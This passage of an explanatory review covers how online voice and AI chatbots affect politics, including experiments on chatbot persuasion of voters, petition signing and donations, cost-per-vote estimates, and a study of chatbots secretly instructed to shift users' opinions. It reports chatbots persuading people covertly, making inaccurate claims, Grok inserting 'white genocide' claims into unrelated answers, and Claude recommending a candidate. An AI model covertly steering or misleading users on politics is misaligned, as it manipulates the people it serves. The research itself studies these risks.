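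The effects, published in 2024, were mostly close to zero. Staying off Facebook or Instagram made no detectable difference to whether people voted, how much they disliked the other party, or whether they thought the election was legitimate. People who stayed off the platforms took less part in politics, mainly because they did less online. Those who gave up Facebook may have been slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but this result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

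This result counts against the idea that Facebook decides elections. It doesn't contradict the studies of Russia or Malaysia, however, because those compared whole places over several years. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it, and may hear from them what she would have read there. By October 2020 most Americans had also had four years to make up their minds about Trump. An effect as small as the 0.39 percentage points that Facebook's message added to turnout in 2010 would also be hard to detect with 20,000 people.

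### What worries Chinese officials

Online voice can change outcomes through elections without a protest movement, but many governments don't hold competitive elections. China is the most thoroughly studied of these cases, and its censors act as if online voice matters only when it could lead to collective action offline.

In 2011, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used computers to download posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites, often before censors had reached them, then checked which had been deleted. They reported in 2013 that the censors concentrated on posts about events that had brought people together offline or might do so, and removed these even if the writer sided with the government. Harsh attacks on leaders and policies were no more likely to disappear than praise, although the researchers had expected criticism to be removed first. After the Fukushima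 nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread that iodised salt protected against radiation, and people rushed to buy it. Posts about the salt did not oppose the state, but they were sending crowds into the shops, and the censors deleted them in large numbers.

The researchers then tested this in an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 sites and wrote their own posts, randomly varying whether each post concerned a real protest and whether it supported or criticised the government. Again the censors mostly targeted the posts about protests, whichever side they took.

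Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky have since argued that the censors were less tolerant than this suggests. Some of the criticism in the 2011 data was a response to official requests for public comment, and uninvited criticism was censored more often. The data also predate Xi Jinping's rule, under which censorship has become stricter. Still, the priority censors gave to collective action fits Tufekci's remark that posting about a protest may threaten the Chinese authorities more than the protest itself, if they can stop the news from spreading beyond the town.

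So Chinese officials seem to care less about what people write than about what they might do next. That should give some power to a writer who hints at taking action. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this by sending online requests to 2,103 county governments, nearly all of those outside the largest cities' districts. Each request appeared to come from a resident in financial trouble who wanted help getting welfare payments. Some requests contained nothing more. Others added a hint that people in the same position might act together, a threat to complain to higher officials, or a mention of long and loyal membership of the Communist Party.

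About a third of the counties replied to the plain request. Hinting at collective action or threatening to complain to higher levels of government each raised the reply rate by roughly eight to ten percentage points. Claims of party loyalty made no difference. Officials were also more likely to reply publicly if the message hinted at collective action.

The residents didn't exist, so no crowd could have followed. Officials responded to a few typed words because they thought one might, which counts against the strong reading as it is usually put. Online voice can get a response without people acting together, as long as officials think they might. But officials think so because Chinese citizens do sometimes protest, so the hint's effect depends on other people's protests. The same may be true of the online campaigns that, as Morozov conceded, got corrupt local officials sacked.

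A reply is also a much smaller result than a change in policy, and the experiment didn't test whether the counties would have paid anybody. The threat to complain to higher officials worked about as well as the hint of collective action, and it requires no crowd, only a superior who might punish the county. It is also unclear how long empty hints would keep working. An official who answers several and never sees a protest may start to ignore them, and would have even more reason to do so if he suspected that someone had fabricated them, as people have done with comments to American regulators.

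## Can AI-generated argument change minds, and can it get people to act?

The studies of VK and Twitter couldn't show which posts changed anyone's vote. Chatbot experiments can come closer, because researchers decide what the chatbot argues for, randomly choose who talks to it and record every word. Most of these experiments test only whether paid participants accept a message, but in 2026 a team in Britain published one that also counted how many people then signed a real petition.

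### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters around the time of the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers had told the chatbot to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to what the participant had said about politics. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

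Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, put the average effect lower, at two to three points, and say a candidate's opponents moved more than supporters did. Talking about policy worked better than talking about the candidate's personality. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

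The 3.9-point shift measures how far Trump voters moved on the scale, not how many changed sides. Someone who slides from 90 to 86 still prefers Trump. So the researchers also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were that day. After the pro-Harris conversations, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one point. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the shift in preferences was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from an advertisement.

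The chatbots were more persuasive in the other two countries. In Canada, people were about five points more likely to say they would vote for Mark Carney after talking to a chatbot that argued for him, and about seven points more likely to choose Pierre Poilievre after talking to one that argued for him. In Poland, the two groups who had talked to opposing chatbots ended up six to nine points apart in their support for each candidate, although this gap combines the effects of both chatbots. The largest shifts were in Massachusetts, where a chatbot arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics moved opinion by more than ten points on the 100-point scale. A likely reason is that few voters had a settled view on psychedelics, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Trump by 2024.

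### Facts, true and false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected nearly 77,000 sets of responses from British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, and people who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

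Part of the models' persuasive effect came from conversation. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than reading a single 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

Tailoring AI-generated arguments to each voter, which many people have worried about, added little to their persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's opinions and reasons, and in some versions nine more details, such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. This may be partly because a chatbot adapts to what people tell it anyway. Someone who says she can't afford a new tax will get an answer about what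 it costs her, whether or not the model was given her age and party.

The number of factual claims mattered much more. The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to a person's moral values did worse than using no particular strategy, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgement and swap personal stories. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada, where the pro-Poilievre chatbot lost about two thirds of its effect when told to avoid facts, though the pro-Carney chatbot lost little.

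Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system to check more than 466,000 of the chatbots' claims, after confirming that its ratings usually agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as broadly accurate. But for one version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts, which also raised its output from fewer than ten claims per conversation to more than 25. Presumably the model runs out of accurate claims when it has to make that many. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that had made chatbots more persuasive would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

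The false claims themselves don't seem to have done the persuading. In one test, a model that researchers told to make things up made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims, which is mildly reassuring, since an honest campaign could check its facts without losing much persuasiveness. But Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the truth.

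A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. That is less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training they received after the main training run. With some extra training for persuasion, a model small enough to run on a laptop roughly matched the less persuasive of those two versions. A small political group could therefore have a chatbot about as persuasive as a large company's product from the year before.

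### Against advertisements and champion debaters

Until the middle of 2025, chatbots seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues had found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements.

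Newer models have been more persuasive than political advertisements. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four of these models with an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Both the chatbots and the advertisement argued that illegal immigrants should pay the same state-college fees as other residents of the state. The advertisement raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised agreement by 13.6 points and the advertisement by 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the participants.

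A chatbot also takes up more of a voter's time than an advertisement. The typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant, which takes several minutes to read and type. The advertisement may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention. The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that facts generally persuade best. Instructing the models to rely on information made little difference to how persuasive most of them were, and it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

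Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger human opponents. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The debaters got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Human and AI persuaders argued by text with British participants, who weren't told which they were talking to. Ordinary members of the public shifted participants' views by 4.7 points, 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations by 6.9, and the debaters by 8.3. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

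The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' score rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and AI stayed about four points ahead.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Without those limits, it produced nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This result is stronger evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the volume themselves, although shorter and slower messages may differ in other ways too. It also suggests that typing put the humans at a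 disadvantage. People speak several times faster than the debaters typed, so a canvasser on a doorstep might trail the AI by less, or not at all.

Participants were bad at noticing when a persuader was wrong. Their sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. The experiments gave participants only one side of the argument, whereas voters ordinarily also hear from the other side, which might correct the errors.

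In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A few points can still matter in a close race, but a single conversation in January would probably have little effect on an autumn election. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study did not test this.

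### If people know it is AI

Campaigns may not be able to hide their use of AI, because the United States, the European Union and Britain are moving towards compulsory disclosure. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform people or openly persuade them.

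People rated the chatbot a little over half a point less acceptable than a human on a seven-point scale, and thought about half a point worse of the organisation behind it. They also said they would be more likely to avoid the campaign in future, yet they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human. In Britain, people who usually avoid talking about politics were more inclined towards the chatbot than other people were. Nobody in this experiment had an actual conversation, so it shows how people judge the practice rather than how well it persuades them.

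Other researchers have found that an AI label can make people more receptive to opposing arguments. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people an argument against their own position. Those who were told that AI had written it were more open to it than those who thought a human had, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less interested in persuading them.

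That advantage probably depends on the AI seeming neutral. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they had heard it described as politically biased. A chatbot carrying a party's logo would presumably face the same suspicion. But suspicion doesn't rule out persuasion, since the voters who talked to Lin and colleagues' chatbots knew the chatbots were meant to persuade them, and their views still shifted.

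### Signing a real petition

People can rate a policy more highly, say 60 instead of 50, without doing anything about it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether chatbots could get people to act, one run in September 2025 and the other in March 2026. The team included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Together, the experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

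The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a real petition from an established organisation. The petitions included calls to reduce the risk of nuclear war, make seats in parliament match votes, oppose facial recognition and end the suffering of mother pigs. Most participants then talked to a chatbot that had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

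Afterwards, people who said they wanted to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their full name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step, which makes the result more convincing than answers to a survey question about whether people would sign.

Persuasive conversations with the chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models, but the researchers had also changed the instructions and two of the eight petitions, so the models may not explain all of the increase. The researchers say these effects are comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier petition experiments, and often larger, though those experiments differed a lot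 from one another.

The conversations also affected what people did with money. In the first experiment, each participant received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could give any of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave an extra eight pence on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. They were also 11.3 points more likely to let that organisation keep the money they had raised instead of moving it to another charity. In the second experiment, people decided where 25 pence of charity money should go, and the chatbot made them 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation behind the petition.

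The result was weaker for a more tedious task, in which participants could raise three pence for the organisation with each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. The persuasive chatbot added 2.3 clicks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

These results are weak evidence against the slacktivism charge. The people who signed more also gave more, whereas donations might have fallen if signing had satisfied their urge to help. But the chatbot could have increased donations directly by more than signing reduced them, and the researchers didn't randomly choose who signed.

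The effect on donations was much larger when the chatbot asked for money directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI compete with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with people who had talked about a non-political topic, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. But when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

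### Why the most convincing chatbots didn't collect the most signatures

In two petition experiments, how much a persuasive chatbot conversation increased support for the petition had little correlation with how much it increased signing. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the conversation, using five models and three kinds of instructions. The correlation between the two effects across these versions was 0.05. In the second experiment, which had eight versions, it was 0.18.

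With only 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. What people said they had learned provides better evidence. In the first experiment, versions that people said taught them more also tended to increase support more, with a correlation of 0.87. But learning had no detectable relationship with signing, and the second experiment gave almost the same result.

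There was the same split between opinion and action when the model was told to present facts about the issue. In the first experiment, this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13. In the second, it was among the best approaches for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while the best approach, which let the model mix all the others, raised it by 23.7. The others included appeals to emotion, help with planning when and how to act, and evidence of what one person's action can achieve. Because all eight worked about equally well, the researchers suspect that the difficulty for a real campaign would be getting people into the conversation.

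Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Facts can therefore change opinions without producing signatures. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 supporters of voting reform and 100 sceptics. A long list of facts might make many of the sceptics less hostile, but few of them will be keen enough to give a campaign group their email address. The supporters don't need the facts, but they may not have got round to signing or known that the petition existed, so a polite request may be enough.

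The researchers checked a simpler explanation, that strong supporters had no room to move up on a seven-point scale, and concluded that it didn't account for the pattern. They had planned the comparison between opinion and action before the second experiment, but the split between supporters and others was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

### The converted as an audience for AI

The petition results suggest that AI content may be most effective at prompting action when it is aimed at people who already agree. In the second experiment, signing rose by nearly 20 points while support rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, so most of the new signers probably agreed with the petition before talking to the chatbot.

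Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. They asked participants to rate their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. Talking to a chatbot that supported their own candidate raised the rating by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters, while talking to the opposing candidate's chatbot made no clear difference. At least half of the participants had already rated their likelihood at 100, so their ratings could not rise. Among the rest, those who talked to their own candidate's chatbot then rated their likelihood of voting four to five points higher than those who talked to the opposing one.

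The results were less consistent elsewhere. In Poland the chatbot made supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski more likely to say they would vote, but not supporters of Karol Nawrocki. In Canada it had no clear overall effect for either candidate's supporters. Canadian supporters who first rated their likelihood of voting below 100 did give higher ratings afterwards, but some of that increase could be random variation, since ratings below 100 can move in either direction and a rating of 100 can only fall.

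Some evidence also suggests that AI content can harden the opinions of people who already agree with it. Stanford University describes surveys by Robb Willer and his colleagues in which people read short policy messages written by AI, and the strongest effects on opinion were among existing supporters. The petition experiments and Lin and colleagues' study found instead that opinions moved more among people who did not already share the chatbot's position. The difference may arise because Willer's participants read messages instead of holding a conversation, in which a chatbot could have answered sceptics' objections.

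For a party with a large online following, this is in theory a more promising use of AI than winning over opponents. But the party's most attentive followers may not need prompting. By contrast, the study's participants included many people who liked a cause but had apparently done nothing about it, and the researchers could recruit them easily because they paid about £12 an hour.

### Paid attention and cheap acts

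The biggest reason to doubt that a campaign could get these results is that participants were paid. A voter at home can close the window after one message. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study kept talking for about seven exchanges when they needed only two to get paid, so they weren't just waiting for the conversation to end. But they had signed up and set aside the time. An eight-week field experiment and estimates of the cost per persuaded voter are a better guide to what happens when people have other things to do.

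The acts were also easy. Signing takes a minute, and the donations came out of small sums that participants had just received. The clicking task took a little more patience and produced the least convincing effect. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot could get someone to join a march, give up an evening for a meeting or take any risk.

These experiments also didn't measure whether people voted. Lin and colleagues recorded people's stated intentions, and the petition experiments didn't test voting at all. As with Facebook's "I Voted" button, an easy act such as signing a petition may respond much more than turnout does. A 20-point rise in petition signatures could easily accompany a rise in turnout too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

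## How many people does AI political content reach, and at what cost?

The people who signed petitions after talking to a chatbot were paid by researchers to have the conversation. A campaign has to find its own audience, and this may matter more than what its message says, because messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing for lower state-college fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbot moved people 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video moved them 0.349 points, with no detectable difference between the two.

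The researchers then tried to find people outside a survey who would talk to the chatbot. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, and 55 people typed something to the chatbot. In March they offered $1 for a conversation. The advertisement was seen by 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote to the chatbot at least twice. At least 66 people claimed the dollar without typing anything. YouTube estimated that a month of advertisements that viewers can't skip would reach 42 million people.

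Even if the chatbot had persuaded all 73 people who talked to it, it would have done no better than an ordinary advertisement that persuaded 0.9% of everyone who saw the invitation. No chatbot comes close to persuading everyone. If it persuades one person in 20, as Chen and colleagues assume, 73 conversations produce three or four votes.

Cheaper AI wouldn't do much to lower the cost of reaching people. Each conversation that followed the unpaid advertisement cost $3.68, of which about five cents went on generating the chatbot's text and nearly all the rest on finding somebody to talk to. American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements in 2026. These may save a campaign the cost of actors and a film crew, but it still has to pay to show them. At five cents a view, 42 million views cost $2.1 million, so saving $50,000 on production would cut the total by only about 2%.

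### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined reach and persuasion in a single figure, the cost of persuading one voter. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube advertisement cost about $50 during the 2024 election. In the survey experiment, the video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about five points a month later. But the researchers had told participants to pay careful attention to the video, which people don't usually do with advertisements, so they reduced the five-point effect to 1% of its size, or 0.05 points. At that rate, persuading one voter takes 2,000 views, which cost $100.

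The estimate for the chatbot uses the full five points, which means one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations. A conversation cost $2.39 through Prolific, a paid survey site, and up to $3.68 through Meta. Persuading one voter therefore cost between $48 and $74, so the chatbot appears to be cheaper than the advertisement.

This result depends heavily on discounting the video's effect but not the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues took the 1% from a survey that asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran on YouTube. Answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest because real campaigns often persuade hardly anyone and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. That is a sensible way to avoid exaggerating what advertisements achieve, but it favours the chatbot in a comparison.

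The right-hand column below is a recalculation that does not appear in the paper. It applies the median of 14% to both methods, which reduces each method's five points to 0.7 points.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per vote, as Chen and colleagues estimate it | Cost per vote if 14% of both effects survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
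| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Meta without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |

With equal discounts, the advertisement is roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper, because the two methods persuade about equally well and a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view.

The experts' guesses were about YouTube, though, not chatbots. Someone who accepts an invitation to talk may pay more attention than someone waiting for a music video to start, so the chatbot's effect might shrink less. But even if it didn't shrink at all, the advertisement would still be cheaper as long as it kept more than about 2% of its effect. At Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, each vote would cost only $5 to $16 even under the 1% assumption.

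Better chatbots would narrow the gap but fall far short of closing it. When Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on the same immigration policy, the chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than an advertisement. That would cut the chatbot's lowest cost per vote by a third, from $341 to about $227.

These prices are approximate. The paper's appendix gives the lasting effect on support for the policy as nearly seven points rather than five, which would reduce every figure in the table by more than a quarter without changing the comparison. The "votes" are people who agreed with a policy in a survey five weeks later, not ballots cast.

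Even a campaign willing to pay $48 per vote would be limited by the number of people it could reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would win 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans, roughly half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They think this may be too optimistic, because people are more willing to answer a university than other organisations, so a party would probably get fewer replies. People recruited through Meta also engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific participants whose opinions the researchers had measured.

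### What happens to persuasion outside surveys

The experts expected most of the effect to disappear because this has happened in campaigns before. In 2018, Joshua Kalla, who worked on the cost study, and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted voters by methods such as canvassing, phone calls and post. They concluded that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. By the time a campaign contacts them, most voters know which party they support and have heard plenty from both sides.

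Conversations can still change minds outside surveys. In a field experiment published in 2016, Broockman and Kalla found that talking to canvassers on the doorstep durably reduced people's prejudice against transgender people. Voters had heard less from campaigns about this issue than they hear about presidential candidates, and the canvassers first had to find someone at home who was willing to talk.

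In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to reconcile evidence from experiments with evidence from ordinary life. An experiment delivers a message to everyone in the treatment group, including people who would normally have changed the channel. In ordinary life, many people avoid political content when they can, and those who seek it out tend to have firm opinions already. Survey experiments on AI have the same weakness, since they also show messages to people who would normally avoid them.

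### A chatbot with secret instructions

The most realistic test of AI persuasion so far dates from the summer and autumn of 2026. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined what happens when a company secretly tells its chatbot to change users' opinions. A clumsy precedent came in May 2025, when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball or sinuses.

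The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Despite offering money, they had to email 4.97 million people to enrol 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service and could import their preferences from another chatbot if they already used one. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

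The first group, 1,422 people, used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The second and third groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, the third group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in survey experiments, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

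The researchers chose basic income partly because they expected few Americans to have fixed views on it. It also fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They instructed the chatbot to wait until such a topic came up, then add a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the first group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share over the remaining three weeks, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. It came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

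After eight weeks, the secret instructions had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also converted one survey question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, into a yes-or-no vote. The secret instructions changed the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance (the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

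The effect was small partly because many people never received the argument, but this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers estimated that the instructions moved the people who did receive it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in the secretly persuasive conversations, compared with 212 in the open ones.

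A similar instruction did change opinions when the subject was certain to come up. In the third week, before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Those participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

The tenfold gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas participants might have last seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up after seeing how small the hidden arguments' effect was, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 40% to 60% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, depending on the measure. If the open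 conversation's effect had faded to the same extent, it would have been 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations, still at least four times the hidden arguments' effect.

Participants whose chatbot had secret instructions rated it as more biased and more eager to persuade than the second group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, about 0.12 standard deviations, and participants didn't use the service noticeably less during the study. But the instructions were mild, and a company that pushed harder would presumably annoy more of its customers.

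Velez and colleagues tested only one issue, basic income, and parts of their study made persuasion easier than it would normally be. They paid participants $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, and their news digest and suggested topics gave the chatbot extra chances to persuade. It would have had fewer chances on other issues, since only 0.3% of conversations on the service concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. People also tend to have firmer views on those issues than on basic income.

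Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The chatbot could make its case at most once in each relevant conversation, and only in passing. It had no special training in persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues found can make models considerably more persuasive. Participants had known the service for only a month when the test began, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The experiment is good evidence that a small, hidden change to a chatbot's instructions does little, but it can't rule out larger effects from a chatbot that people have trusted for years and that argues at length whenever they ask about politics.

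### Voters who start the conversation

Some voters now bring up the election with chatbots themselves, so campaigns and companies wouldn't need to find openings to raise it with them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when a Los Angeles voter asked Claude how to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another challenger.

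Such voters were still a small minority in the 2026 midterms. About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. But *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports from an October Pew survey that only 8% of adults were using them to find information about that year's elections. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) reports from the same survey that the figure was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Of those who did ask about the elections, it reports that 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on issues, 71% wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote. That last group is about 3% of all adults.

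Surveys that asked people about their plans mostly produced higher numbers than surveys that asked what they had done. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by political consultants in which one voter in five planned to use AI to look into a race on the ballot. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so they don't prove that voters failed to follow through, but reported use is a safer guide than intentions.

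The figures are similar in other countries. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a British survey in which 9% of respondents had used chatbots for political information and 4.5% had used them to help decide how to vote. Another 14.1% said they might do so in future. In the Netherlands, about one citizen in ten was likely to ask a chatbot for election advice.

Politics is even rarer in records of actual conversations. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data from April and May 2026 released by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations and ranked 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues quote a later Anthropic analysis of the last full week of September, in which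 elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of American conversations and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. A much broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%.

The share of people who discuss the election, however, can be much higher than the share of conversations about it. If each conversation had a 0.5% chance of being about the election, about a third of users who have ten conversations a week would discuss it at least once in eight weeks. The true share would be lower, because a few enthusiasts probably account for many of the election conversations. Pew's figure of 8% of adults is compatible with this, since it equals about 16% of those who use chatbots. Claude may also be unrepresentative, because only about 4% of American adults used it in a given week in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

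Political use rises as elections approach. Eight states with enough data held congressional primaries in May, and Free Systems compared them with 22 states whose primaries came later. The primaries increased the share of Claude conversations about politics by about 20%. With so few states, the increase could be a fluke, but only two of the 210 topics compared rose more, and related subjects such as geopolitics and news writing showed no similar increase. Free Systems expected the share to reach about 0.7% with the general election in November, which would still be tiny.

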